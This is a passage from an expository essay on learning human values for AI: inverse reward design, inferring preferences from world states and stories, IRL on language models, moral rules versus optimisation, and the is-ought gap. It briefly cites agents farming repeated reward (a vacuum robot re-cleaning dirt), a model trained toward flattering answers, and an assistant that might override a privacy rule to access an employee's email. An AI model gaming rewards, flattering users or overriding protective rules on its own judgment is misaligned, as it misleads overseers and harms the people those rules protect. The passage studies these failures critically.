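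*Inverse reward design* treats Alice's written reward as evidence of what she wants. It assumes she was likely to write a reward that led to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind, but assumes nothing about other environments. One way to approximate the inference is to work out how the robot would behave under the written reward in the environment Alice had in mind, pretend that she demonstrated this behaviour, and run IRL on it. β sets how many such demonstrations the robot pretends to have seen, so it is higher for a designer who is good at writing rewards.

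Suppose a designer gives a care robot 1 point for each dose of medicine a patient takes, and tests it only on patients who want their medicine. The true reward for forcing a dose on someone who refuses might include an extra −10, 0 or +10. All three would have led to the same behaviour in the tests, so the robot can't rule any out. If it considers them equally likely, the extra term averages 0, so a robot that maximises average reward expects 1 point for forcing the dose and will do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst reward function that remains plausible. Forcing the dose is then worth 1 − 10 = −9 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the robot leaves the patient alone.

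"Inverse Reward Design" tested this on simulated maps. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and the target, while lava covered 5% of the terrain in the test maps. Robots using inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the robots had no feature for lava and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. The task became much harder when the written reward depended on a program that classified terrain, because the program sometimes mistook lava for the target. No human designers took part, so the experiments don't show whether people make the kind of mistakes the method assumes.

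Planning for the worst also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. In the care home, the unfamiliar thing might be calling an ambulance. If no emergency occurred in the tests, the call could also be worth −10, 0 or +10, so the cautious robot won't make it. Doing nothing looks safe only because the designer gave it a value of 0, but it is a poor choice when someone has collapsed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer more questions in such cases.

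The method also assumes the designer considered everything in the test environment. If some test patients did refuse their medicine, and she forgot to penalise force, the robot would take her omission as evidence that she didn't mind it. She could make fewer of these mistakes by working on one environment at a time. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and treats them all as evidence about one underlying reward. The paper reports that this reduced the burden on designers and improved the robot's performance.

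### What an unbroken vase reveals

People also leave evidence of their preferences in the places they use. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine a robot that has to cross a room with a fragile vase in the middle. Its owner has told it where to go but hasn't mentioned the vase. She has been using the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

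Suppose she has crossed the room five times without breaking the vase, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which would have broken it. If she didn't care about the vase, the chance of her avoiding it all five times would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If breaking it were worth −3 to her and β were 1, the chance would be 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95 for each crossing and about 78% for all five. A robot that initially assigned the two possibilities equal probability should now assign a probability of 0.78/(0.78 + 0.03) ≈ 96% to her caring.

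Shah and colleagues use this kind of reasoning with the maximum causal entropy model of behaviour. Their algorithm considers all the histories that could have led to the present state and finds the reward under which that state is most probable. Jeon and colleagues' version treats "intact" and "broken" as the two options. With the same penalty of −3, "intact" has a probability of 95% if she cares and 50% if she doesn't, so the robot would be only 66% sure that she cares. This version counts the five crossings as a single choice, which seems to waste some of the evidence.

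In small simulated rooms, Shah and colleagues' algorithm avoided the vase without being told to. It also picked apples after finding two in a basket near some trees, though the reward it was given was zero. A simpler rule, which penalised any change to the room, worked for the vase but failed when the room contained a moving toy train, because the robot immediately broke the train to stop it from changing position.

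The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from the owner's usual route. She would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about her preference and broke it. Surprisingly, the robot did better when it didn't know where she had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase.

The robot also needed hand-written features and a complete model of how actions change the room. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned versions and reproduced a particular skill in simulated robots from a single state.

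The main difficulty on moral questions is that people don't choose everything about their world. Shah and colleagues note that their method wouldn't discover that we want oxygen in the atmosphere, because we didn't put it there. It can also mistake inability for indifference. When the algorithm assumed that the owner had been picking apples for 100 steps and collected only two, it inferred that she didn't care much about apples. By the same reasoning, if a town had housed only two homeless families in ten years, its residents would appear not to care about homelessness, even if they lacked the money or authority to do more. A town hall with steps but no ramp is also better evidence about the people who paid for the building than about those who can't get in.

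### Learning norms from stories

Stories describe a much wider range of situations than anyone could record. *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, proposes that a machine could learn a culture's unstated values by reading its stories. They later developed a system called Quixote with a colleague. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, describe how it turns a set of stories about the same task into a reward:

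1. It groups sentences that describe the same event and discards those that fit no group.
2. It arranges the events in a tree, in which each path from the root is one acceptable way for the story to go.
3. The designer matches the events to actions the agent can take.
4. The agent earns points for each action that moves it to the next event on its path.

The tree stops the agent from collecting the same points repeatedly. Without it, an agent that earned points for entering a building could keep going in and out, much as the vacuum robot kept cleaning up the same dirt.

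The researchers tested Quixote in a small simulated town where an agent had to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. They wrote 213 stories themselves and matched the events to actions by hand. For each step forward in a story, the agent earned 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that contained that event. It lost 1 point for anything else. The agent learned to get a prescription, withdraw money, buy the medicine and go home, although it could have stolen the medicine. People then watched it alongside an agent that earned points only for bringing medicine home. They found the story-trained agent more humanlike in 74 of 108 comparisons, chose the other agent in 20, and saw no difference in 14.

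A humanlike routine isn't necessarily a moral one. Quixote's agent learned that buying medicine was the next event in the stories, not that theft is wrong. If it had come across a collapsed stranger on the way to the pharmacy, it would have lost a point for every step it spent helping, because he wasn't in any of the stories. Riedl and Harrison recognised the general problem, and Vice's *AI can learn values from reading* quotes their warning that "it is possible that extreme circumstances will result in psychotic-appearing behavior".

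Later work tried to learn norms that apply to more than one task. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) used *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which one boy behaves badly and the other behaves well, because most stories don't state their norms. The resulting model could judge descriptions of behaviour from a new task without further training. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) used such a model to steer agents that also had an ordinary task reward. These agents behaved more considerately than agents with the task reward alone, and the designer could write the task reward without thinking about norms.

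A designer could now ask a large language model to judge each action and use its answer as the reward. This would remove much of the work of writing stories and matching events by hand, but it assumes that the model's answers reflect norms people hold and don't depend on how the designer describes the action. The text that the model learns from is also selective, because people write about dramatic betrayals more often than about routine acts like returning a borrowed pen, and some groups write far more than others.

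### When the demonstrator is a language model

Language-model training combines several of these shortcuts. Learning to predict human text is cloning, and fitting a reward to people's choices between answers is IRL in the broad sense that Jeon and colleagues propose. Researchers can also treat the trained model as the demonstrator and infer which reward would explain its answers.

Suppose developers train a model to earn a high reward *R*, with a penalty of strength *c* for moving away from its earlier behaviour π₀. In the ideal case, the probability of giving answer *y* to question *x* becomes

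$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/c}$$

This is the Boltzmann rule with 1/*c* in place of β, applied to a model that already had habits. Say that a model used to give an honest answer 20% of the time and a flattering one 80% of the time, and that after training it gives each half the time. With *c* at 1, the reward for honesty must have been higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} = \ln 4 \approx 1.4$$

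An observer who saw only the finished model would see it choose each answer equally often and infer a gap of zero. It is similarly hard to infer the values of a person who is struggling against an old habit, because her present behaviour doesn't show how much of the habit she has already overcome.

A language model is in some ways an ideal subject for IRL. Researchers can put it in as many situations as they like and ask the same question thousands of times, which comes close to the complete control that Amin and Singh thought unrealistic. Developers who kept the training reward can check the inferred reward against it, even though nobody wrote the model's behaviour by hand. But the formula gives only differences between answers to the same question, and real training may stop well short of the ideal case. A mismatch could mean that the method failed or that the model learned something other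 than what the developers rewarded. Even a perfect match would recover only the training reward, including any preference for flattery that the people comparing the answers had put into it.

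## Can simple moral rules stand in for an inferred objective?

A designer could skip IRL and give the machine a short list of moral rules, such as "don't lie" and "don't take what belongs to someone else". Following a rule usually takes far less computation than finding the best action, and people can read the rule and object to it. Such rules work well in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones the machine has to judge when to make an exception, which often requires the same knowledge of people's preferences that IRL was supposed to supply.

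### The cost of finding the best action

Suppose a care robot has 20 jobs to do overnight. The order matters, because a patient who gets her painkiller early may sleep until morning, but if she has to wait she may wake the whole ward. Assume the robot already knows what everyone wants and can evaluate a complete schedule in a billionth of a second. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × ... × 1 possible orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so checking them all would take 77 years. With 10 jobs it would take a few thousandths of a second, and with 21 jobs about 1,600 years.

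Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as *n*². Checking every order takes a number of steps that grows much faster than that. Cleverer methods often exist, but they rely on some pattern in the values. If the value of a schedule can depend on the order in any way, the robot can't be sure it has found the best schedule until it has checked them all.

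Predicting consequences can be just as hard. A standard tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make which others more or less likely. Calculating probabilities in an arbitrary network, either exactly or approximately, is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast general method would also give fast solutions to a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If the robot sees only part of its surroundings and has to plan for an unlimited future, no algorithm can find the best plan in every case.

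Rules can avoid much of this work. In 2020, Felix Lindner and colleagues compared how hard it is to check a plan against different moral principles. If a principle only forbids certain kinds of act, the machine can check the steps one by one, so the time grows in proportion to the length of the plan. Checking a plan against the utilitarian principle they studied, which judges a plan by its results, belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than the NP-hard problems common in practice.

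How much computation a moral rule saves depends on the rule. A robot can obey "never give a drug without a prescription" by checking a patient's record, but to obey "do no harm" it has to predict harm, which takes the computation the rule was meant to save. A rule like "follow whatever practice would be best if everyone followed it" also takes a lot of computation, because finding the stable arrangement with the highest total benefit is NP-hard in general.

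These results all describe the worst case. A robot can easily schedule six jobs, and it can often find a good schedule quickly if it doesn't need the best one. But the results rule out a machine that finds the best action in every situation, so any machine will have to simplify somewhere, as people do when they use a threshold or a tally to choose between patients.

### More people or more foresight

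Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe two ways to simplify. An agent can reduce *breadth*, which is the number of people and relationships it represents separately, or *depth*, which is how many steps ahead it follows the consequences. They assume that the cost of reasoning is

$$\text{cost} = \alpha b + \beta b H^{p}$$

where *b* is breadth, *H* is depth, and α, β and *p* are constants. If all three constants are 1 and the agent has a budget of 120, it can look 11 steps ahead while keeping track of 10 people and relationships. With 20 it can look only 5 steps ahead, and with 40 only 2.

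One example is a moderator on a small social network. Two users are extremists, two are moderates, and a fifth user connects the two pairs. The moderator can sanction only the extremists or sanction the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads. The table gives the total value of each option, with numbers closer to zero being better.

| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
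|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions all three, because this quickly stops extreme views from reaching the moderates. Over a longer period, the connector's resentment reaches everyone, and sanctioning only the extremists works better. Too little breadth leads to the same mistake, because a moderator who groups the connector with the extremists can't sanction only the extremists, however far ahead she looks. Kanwal and colleagues chose the numbers, so the example shows that such reversals can happen but not how often they do.

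The example also creates a problem for IRL. Two moderators with identical values would make opposite choices if one looked two steps ahead and the other ten. A learner that assumed both foresaw everything would infer that they had different values.

In this framework, rules save effort by removing options before planning starts. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are about 9.8 million possible plans. A rule that forbids two of the five actions leaves 59,049. But Kanwal and colleagues point out that an agent that considers more people over a longer period finds more ways for a plan to break some rule, and may be left with no permitted plan.

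They also take the true moral value of every outcome as given. Their argument explains why a machine that knew what mattered might still use rules to save time, but it doesn't help a designer who hopes rules will make it unnecessary to find out what matters.

### Rules as approximations of a fair agreement

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose a standard that rules can approximate. They start from *contractualism*, a family of moral theories in which the right action depends on what people would agree to under fair conditions. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate with full information and unlimited time. One formula for the outcome, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the option *x* that gives the largest product of everyone's gains:

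$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

Here Δ*uᵢ*(*x*) is how much person *i* gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose two flatmates can share a car in two ways. One gives each a gain of 4, and the other gives them gains of 9 and 1. The second has the larger total (10 against 8), but the first has the larger product (16 against 9), so the bargainers would choose the first.

Nobody can hold a negotiation like this before every decision. Levine and colleagues therefore want an AI agent to choose among cheaper methods. It could apply an existing rule, ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same thing, or simulate the negotiation. For a new and important problem, it could bring the people themselves together. The agent should pick the method *m* with the highest expected benefit after subtracting its cost *C*:

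$$\max_{m}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

Suppose the flatmates' best arrangement is worth 16 points, and the agent loses 1 point for applying a rule or 5 for simulating a negotiation. The simulation always finds the best arrangement, so it scores 16 − 5 = 11. The rule finds it in ordinary cases, scoring 16 − 1 = 15, but achieves nothing in exceptional ones, scoring 0 − 1 = −1. The agent should therefore use the rule unless it thinks the chance of an exception is above 25%.

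Because the formula subtracts a cost from a product of gains, how carefully the agent thinks depends on a choice of units that people's behaviour can't determine. If the designer records one flatmate's gains in units half the size, all of her numbers double and so do the products. The flatmates would still choose the same arrangement, but the agent should now start simulating when the chance of an exception reaches 12.5%. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to make their idea precise, so this problem may be fixable.

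### An experiment with language models

Levine and colleagues tried the idea on four language models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They developed their prompts on 130 stories in which a stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property while the neighbour is away. In one "hard" story, the stranger offers $1 million to replace one flower with a plastic one. In an "easy" one, he offers ten cents to pour concrete down the drains.

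The main test used 120 hard and 120 easy stories about AI agents. In one hard story, an office assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of an employee called Chloe, who is travelling and can't be reached. The email would rescue a product launch, which would bring the team a $1.2 million bonus pool and protect Chloe's job for two years. The models responded to each story under four different instructions.

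| Instruction | Easy stories | Hard stories | Text generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer yes or no | Nearly all correct | Noticeably less accurate | Very little |
| Apply the most obvious rules | Nearly all correct | Low accuracy | Little |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly all correct | Nearly all correct | The most |
| First choose between rules and negotiation | Nearly all correct | Between rules and negotiation | In between, with less on easy stories |

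Models told they could choose their method mostly used rules for the easy stories and negotiated more often for the hard ones. This instruction helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

The results show that a prompt can get a model to spend more effort where a rule gives the wrong answer by the researchers' standard. They are weaker evidence that the model's moral judgment improved. Levine and colleagues decided which answers were correct by asking what would benefit everyone involved, and in the negotiation prompt they told the models to look for the same thing. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard story and keep it in every easy one. In the prompt for choosing a method, they recommended negotiation when a situation was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate, which nearly describes the hard stories. Someone who thinks Chloe's archive should stay private whatever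 the bonus would mark many of the rule-based answers as correct.

The stories also state most of the facts an agent would have to find out for itself. The assistant knows that the email isn't sensitive and that Chloe wants the project to succeed. A real assistant would have to infer how she feels about her privacy, perhaps from her past behaviour, and could easily overestimate her willingness to let it use an email it needs for its task. To simulate her side of a negotiation, it needs a model of what she wants, and a wrong model could lead it to break a rule that was protecting her.

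### When may someone jump the queue?

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) examine the rule against cutting in line, which has many exceptions. They suggest that a deli customer who drops his spoon can probably get a new one without queuing again. Someone who wants a glass of tap water can usually go to the front too, but someone who wants a soda can't, even if serving it would delay the others by the same amount. If these intuitions are right, adding "unless it takes less than ten seconds" to the rule would not capture its exceptions.

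Awad and colleagues recruited 407 participants online and kept the data from 301 who passed attention checks. Each participant read about one setting, either the deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom queue (7) or airport security (6). Participants judged whether cutting in was acceptable. They also made estimates, such as how long the delay would be, how much the person cutting in would benefit, and what would happen if people could always cut in for that reason. The last question is a rough test of whether everyone could agree to an exception. These estimates let the researchers examine whether judgments depended on outcomes, on possible agreement, or on both.

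Awad and colleagues expect machines to have trouble with exceptions whether designers write the rules or the machines learn them. A written rule may be too general for an unusual case, and a learned rule may fail when a legitimate exception looks very different from the training examples. For instance, a machine trained on ordinary deli customers may never have seen someone rush in to buy water for an injured cyclist.

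A machine could handle more of these cases if it knew what a rule was for. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If every affected neighbour has been invited to a New Year's party and agreed to the noise, stopping the party at ten protects nobody. A machine that knew this could let the party continue. If it only assumed that everyone had agreed, it might overlook a neighbour who was ill in bed and hadn't answered the invitation.

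### Norms that depend on the past

In 2017, Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz criticised the proposal to align machines with human values through IRL. One of their objections was that norms often depend on what happened earlier, and an ordinary reward function represents such norms badly.

A booking clerk with one bus seat left may sell it to a man who asks for it, unless she has already promised it to somebody else. If the state records only the number of seats and the man's request, the reward function must assign the same reward to selling him the seat whether or not she made the promise, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases. A learner that observed her selling the last seat half the time and refusing the other half would infer that she was indifferent, even though she followed the same norm every time.

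The usual reply is that the designer should add the promise to the state, as with the tenant's rent payment. This works for any norm that depends on a limited amount of history, but each yes-or-no fact about the past can double the number of states, so 20 such facts could turn each original state into more than a million. In practice, many combinations never occur, and a neural network with memory doesn't need to list them all.

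The harder part is knowing which facts to record. A designer who realises that promises matter could have written down the norm herself. If she doesn't realise it, she could give the learner the whole history, but then many more explanations would fit the same behaviour. The learner might infer, for example, that the clerk refuses to sell seats after a phone call.

In a reward function, enough reward from other sources can also outweigh any norm. If breaking a promise has a reward of −10, eleven favours worth 1 each are enough to justify it. If a designer raised the penalty to a million, even a one in 100,000 chance of breaking a promise would have an expected penalty of 10, so the machine would avoid any useful action that carried that risk and was worth less than 10. Absolute rules don't entirely avoid this problem, since someone still has to decide how small a risk of breaking them is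 acceptable.

Arnold and his colleagues favoured a hybrid system in which explicit norms limit what the machine may do and a learned reward guides its choices within those limits. The norm would stop the clerk's computer from selling a promised seat, and the reward would help it choose among people with no prior claim. The operators could read the norm, check the record to see whether the computer had followed it, and add a new norm without collecting more demonstrations.

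### Learning the rules

Designers don't have to write all of these norms themselves. In 2020, Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry published a method for inferring constraints from demonstrations when the person's goal is already known. It looks for things the person avoids even though they would help her reach that goal. Suppose a nurse wants to reach the pharmacy quickly, and maximum entropy IRL predicts that she will cut through a patient's room on 60% of her trips. She makes five trips and never cuts through the room. Ruling out the shortcut makes each route she did take 1/0.4 = 2.5 times more probable, and all five trips together about 98 times more probable.

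The learner adds constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the explanation of the nurse's behaviour. It has to stop at some point, because forbidding everything she didn't do would fit her five trips best. Her behaviour also doesn't show whether she was respecting the patient's privacy or had found the door locked.

Other methods learn norms about sequences of events. Kasenberg and Scheutz used *temporal logic*, which adds ideas such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, and searched for formulas that would explain a demonstrator's behaviour. The clerk's norm might look like this:

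$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{promised} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{sell to others}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{released})\big)$$

**G** means "always", ¬ means "not", and **W** means that the first condition holds unless and until the second one occurs. After promising someone the seat, the clerk must not sell it to anyone else unless that person releases her from the promise. People can read and dispute this formula more easily than a table of rewards. A planning program still has to keep track of the past, which it typically does by turning the formula into extra states. The learner also has to choose among formulas that fit equally well, such as one about all promises and one about promises made before noon.

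GenEth, a program by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, learns from ethicists' judgments about cases instead of from observed behaviour. For each case, the ethicists describe how much each possible action satisfies or violates various duties, and say which action is right. The program then searches for a principle that agrees with their judgments.

Suppose a patient refuses her medicine and a robot could tell her doctor. In one case, telling the doctor scores 2 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting her choice, and ethicists say the robot should tell. In another, the scores are 1 and −1, and they say it shouldn't. "Tell if the score for preventing harm is at least 2" fits both judgments, but so does "tell if the two scores add up to more than zero". These principles give different answers when the scores are 3 and −3, so the ethicists would have to judge that case too. With this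 approach, ethicists judge directly what ought to happen, so it doesn't have to be inferred from what people do. But the principle will depend on which ethicists take part and which duties they think to include.

Some default rules are meant to prevent damage without any knowledge of people's values. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising an agent for actions, such as breaking a vase, that prevent it from reaching situations it could otherwise have reached. Alexander Turner and colleagues instead penalised changes in the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals, which can be chosen at random. With either penalty, the designer doesn't have to list every fragile object. These penalties are useful precautions but a poor substitute for moral rules. A strong penalty might stop a robot from breaking a window to rescue someone, and the robot might incur no penalty for lying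 to a patient if the lie left its options unchanged.

### Conflicting rules and the people who choose them

Even good rules can conflict. Suppose a hospital robot must never lie and must never reveal a patient's condition. A visitor asks whether her friend is dying. The robot could decline to answer, but if it normally reassures the visitors of patients who aren't dying, she will infer from its refusal that her friend is.

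The designer could rank the rules, but a robot that always puts privacy first will lie to protect a trivial medical detail, and one that always puts honesty first will reveal a serious diagnosis to avoid a harmless evasion. Kasenberg and Scheutz later developed a method that gives each norm a weight and lets an agent suspend norms in the way that minimizes the total weighted penalty. This is more flexible, but someone has to supply the weights, which is the task that led researchers to IRL. A learner could perhaps infer them from how experienced nurses handle such conflicts. It would then have to learn only the weights of a few known norms, not a complete moral objective, though nurses who mostly avoid these situations would provide little evidence.

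Somebody also has to choose the rules. Levine and colleagues suggest taking them from democratic institutions and local communities, and asking the public about existing and proposed rules online. This would give the rules more legitimacy than a list written by a company's engineers, but it wouldn't guarantee that they were good. Drivers keep to one side of the road because everyone else does, so the rule's survival doesn't show that the other side would be worse. The choice of side hardly matters, but a custom about who looks after elderly parents might survive for the same reason and be very unfair.

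The simulated negotiation could help identify unfair rules, but its result depends on what each person has without an agreement. If two people are dividing 10 units and would otherwise get nothing, the Nash solution gives them 5 each. If the first person would have 6 units anyway, he gets 8 and the other person gets 2, because (8 − 6) × (2 − 0) = 4 is the largest possible product. He gets more because he can more easily walk away. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that other versions of contractualism use different standards, such as principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A designer who considered the first person's advantage unjust could start both people from zero, but would have to make that judgment before the bargaining began.

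## Does what people do show what they ought to do?

At best, inverse reinforcement learning reveals what people are trying to achieve, and people sometimes try to achieve things they shouldn't. Suppose an employer offers women £2,000 a year less than men for the same job. A learner observes all his offers and has the right features, the right discount rate and an accurate model of his mistakes. It correctly infers that he prefers to pay women less, so a machine that pursued the inferred objective would underpay women too.

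The objection behind this example has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Behaviour is evidence of people's motives.
2. Some of those motives are selfish or cruel, and others come from mistakes.
3. A faithful inference reproduces the motives it finds, good or bad.
4. Therefore, an objective faithfully inferred from behaviour will sometimes lead a machine to act wrongly.

Solving the technical problems of inference wouldn't show us what people ought to do, because a system that learned from a prejudiced employer would just reproduce the prejudice more accurately. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, traces the difficulty to the distinction between facts and values. We can't work out what people ought to do just by studying what they do, or even what they believe, because they could be wrong.

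What people do doesn't by itself show what they ought to do, a problem known as the gap between "is" and "ought". For example, the fact that most employers in a town pay women less doesn't show whether they should. To conclude that they should, we would need another premise, such as "employers ought to do what most employers do", which hardly anyone would accept. A designer who uses an inferred reward as a moral objective also relies on an extra premise, roughly that a machine ought to pursue what people's behaviour shows they want. The designer has to defend this premise or find a better one, though behaviour can still be relevant to morality.

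### What a choice leaves out

Economists have argued for decades about how much choices reveal. Amartya Sen criticised the theory of revealed preference in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977). The theory defines utility by what a person chooses, so an egoist and a devoted altruist both maximise their own utility as long as their choices are consistent.

Sen thought that this approach presumed "both too little and too much". It presumes too little because we have other ways to learn what people want, such as asking them. It presumes too much because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, and the person's own welfare may be only one of them.

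Sen distinguished two ways concern for others can affect a choice. Suppose a man donates to a campaign against torture. If hearing about torture makes him feel ill, his concern is *sympathy*, since his own welfare depends on how others are doing. If he donates because he thinks torture is wrong, whether or not donating makes him feel better, he acts from *commitment*. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that the difference lies in the person's reason for choosing, not in how much he expects to benefit.

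An IRL system would observe the same donation in both cases and could infer the same reward. But a machine serving the man would need to distinguish these motives. If he only wanted relief from distress, the machine could help him by hiding news about torture. If he was acting from commitment, hiding the news would frustrate what he was trying to do.

Commitments can also make sensible choices look inconsistent. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses Sen's example of a polite guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one when there are two. Suppose she takes an apple 10% of the time when there is one and 90% of the time when there are two. With β at 1 and the reward for taking nothing set at 0, the Boltzmann rule gives an apple a reward of ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2 in the first case and ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.5 in the second, so no single reward for an apple fits both.

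Recording whether an apple is the last one would fix this, but the designer has to know that it matters, as with the booking clerk's promises. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

*Rational Fools* also proposed that people have *metarankings*, or rankings of their own preference rankings. A manager might hire his nephew over a better candidate while wishing he were less partial to his family. His choice reveals the ranking he acts on. The ranking he would rather have is probably closer to his moral view, but he may never act on it.

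### Six possible targets

Gabriel distinguishes six things a designer might align a machine with. The table shows how an AI assistant aligned with each might respond if the employer told it to keep the wage bill down.

| Target | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Offers everyone the legal minimum, even if the whole staff leaves |
| Expressed intentions | Saves money where this won't damage the business |
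| Revealed preferences | Offers women £2,000 less, as he does |
| Informed preferences | Makes the offers he would make if he were rational and knew the facts |
| Interests | Does what is best for him, which might include underpaying people who won't complain |
| Values | Makes the offers it morally ought to make, as he or his society defines this |

Gabriel classes IRL as a revealed-preference approach. He objects that people often prefer things that harm them, and that some of their preferences are malicious or concern how other people live. People also adapt their preferences to their circumstances. A woman who has had low pay offers all her life may accept another without bargaining, while a man holds out for more. A learner that observed both might infer that money matters less to her and that the employer's offers therefore suit everyone.

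Some versions of IRL come closer to informed preferences. The learner that allowed for impatience, for example, could infer that a diner preferred the café although she had eaten more doughnuts. But as Gabriel points out, a designer who wants informed preferences has to correct the ones people show, so the result no longer comes from observation alone. Even well-informed people can be unkind. The employer might know all the relevant facts, reason well, and still want to pay women less.

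Gabriel favours aligning machines with values, but accepts that in practice they can only be aligned with people's *beliefs* about value. These beliefs are also facts about people, and they can be wrong, but they are at least about what is valuable. Many employers who underpay women would agree that equal work deserves equal pay, and that stated belief is a better guide to what is fair than the wages they pay.

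### Serving people without copying them

Russell replies that the machine he proposes doesn't adopt the motives it learns about, just as the robot can fetch coffee without wanting any. If the machine saw a man steal baby formula, it should learn that he wants to feed his baby, not that stealing is good. It could then help him find a food bank. It would also be serving the shopkeeper, who doesn't want to lose his stock.

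This is a good answer when somebody does wrong as a means to a harmless end and the machine can find another means. It is less convincing when the person wants the harm itself. Suppose ten residents would each gain 3 from seeing an unpopular family leave their street, and the family would lose 20. A machine that added up everyone's preferences would calculate a net gain of 30 − 20 = 10 from driving the family out, even though it had no malice of its own.

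The designer could tell the machine to ignore malicious preferences. That seems right, but it is a moral judgement that he can't get from the residents' behaviour. He would also have to decide which preferences count as malicious. A resident who wants the family to leave because they play loud music at night isn't obviously malicious. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that supporters of the preference-based approach, including Russell, recognise anti-social preferences as a challenge for it.

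### Learning from good people

A designer could avoid many bad motives by choosing whom the machine observes. For example, a hospital might train a care robot on the behavior of its kindest nurses. Gabriel points out that the designer must then be able to reliably identify a moral expert, which requires some standard of good conduct.

That doesn't make the approach circular, because people can often recognise a good nurse without being able to write down what makes her good, just as they can recognise a backflip they couldn't program. Demonstrations from nurses the hospital's managers trust would give the robot much more detail than the managers could supply themselves.

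The managers' choice of nurses can still go wrong in the same way as the employer's choice of salaries. The managers choose the nurses they admire, who may be the ones who never complain about staffing. Good nurses also differ. One may tell a dying patient the truth at once, while another waits for him to ask. A robot that learned from both might speak up half the time, which neither nurse would recommend. A nurse worth imitating at a bedside may also be a poor guide to how the hospital should divide its budget.

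### What people would endorse on reflection

Another reply is that a machine should pursue what people would endorse after careful thought, since reflection might lead them to reject their worse motives. But ordinary behaviour seldom shows what they would endorse. The employer may never have compared his offers to men and women, in which case his record doesn't show whether he would keep the difference if he knew about it.

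Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as *resource-rational*, meaning that they make sensible use of limited time and attention. On this view, many apparent biases are ways to save effort, and the learner can give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. This would avoid having to list every human bias in advance. But a long pause can also be a sign of confusion. In the hard kidney cases, people's less typical answers were also their slower ones, so a learner that simply trusted slower answers would have given extra weight to the less typical ones.

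The assistant could instead show the employer his pay figures, just as a designer could show someone what her rule about dependents implies. He might be embarrassed and raise the women's salaries, but if he sees the figures and doesn't care, reflection hasn't helped. Gabriel cites Hume's view that being rational and fully informed is compatible with any goal, including harming others. Some philosophers disagree and think reason rules out worthless goals, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass at the expense of health and relationships. But they don't agree on which goals reason requires.

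Asking people to reflect can also change what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences by interacting with AI systems, and that these preferences have several layers, so it is unclear which one a machine should treat as authoritative. The employer might endorse the present pay gap if the assistant showed him only the cost of raising salaries, but reject it if he saw only letters from women he had underpaid. He would have reflected in both cases, so a designer would need some account of fair persuasion to decide which answer to trust.

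### One shared morality, imperfectly followed

Perhaps individual faults matter less if the machine learns from enough people. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, study a case in which everyone shares one underlying reward function but each person has a slightly distorted version of it. If *w*\* is the list of shared weights, person *i* acts on

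$$w_i = w^* + \eta_i$$

where η*ᵢ* is random noise, drawn independently for each person. Everyone chooses perfectly according to their own weights, and the learner tries to find a policy that does well by the shared ones.

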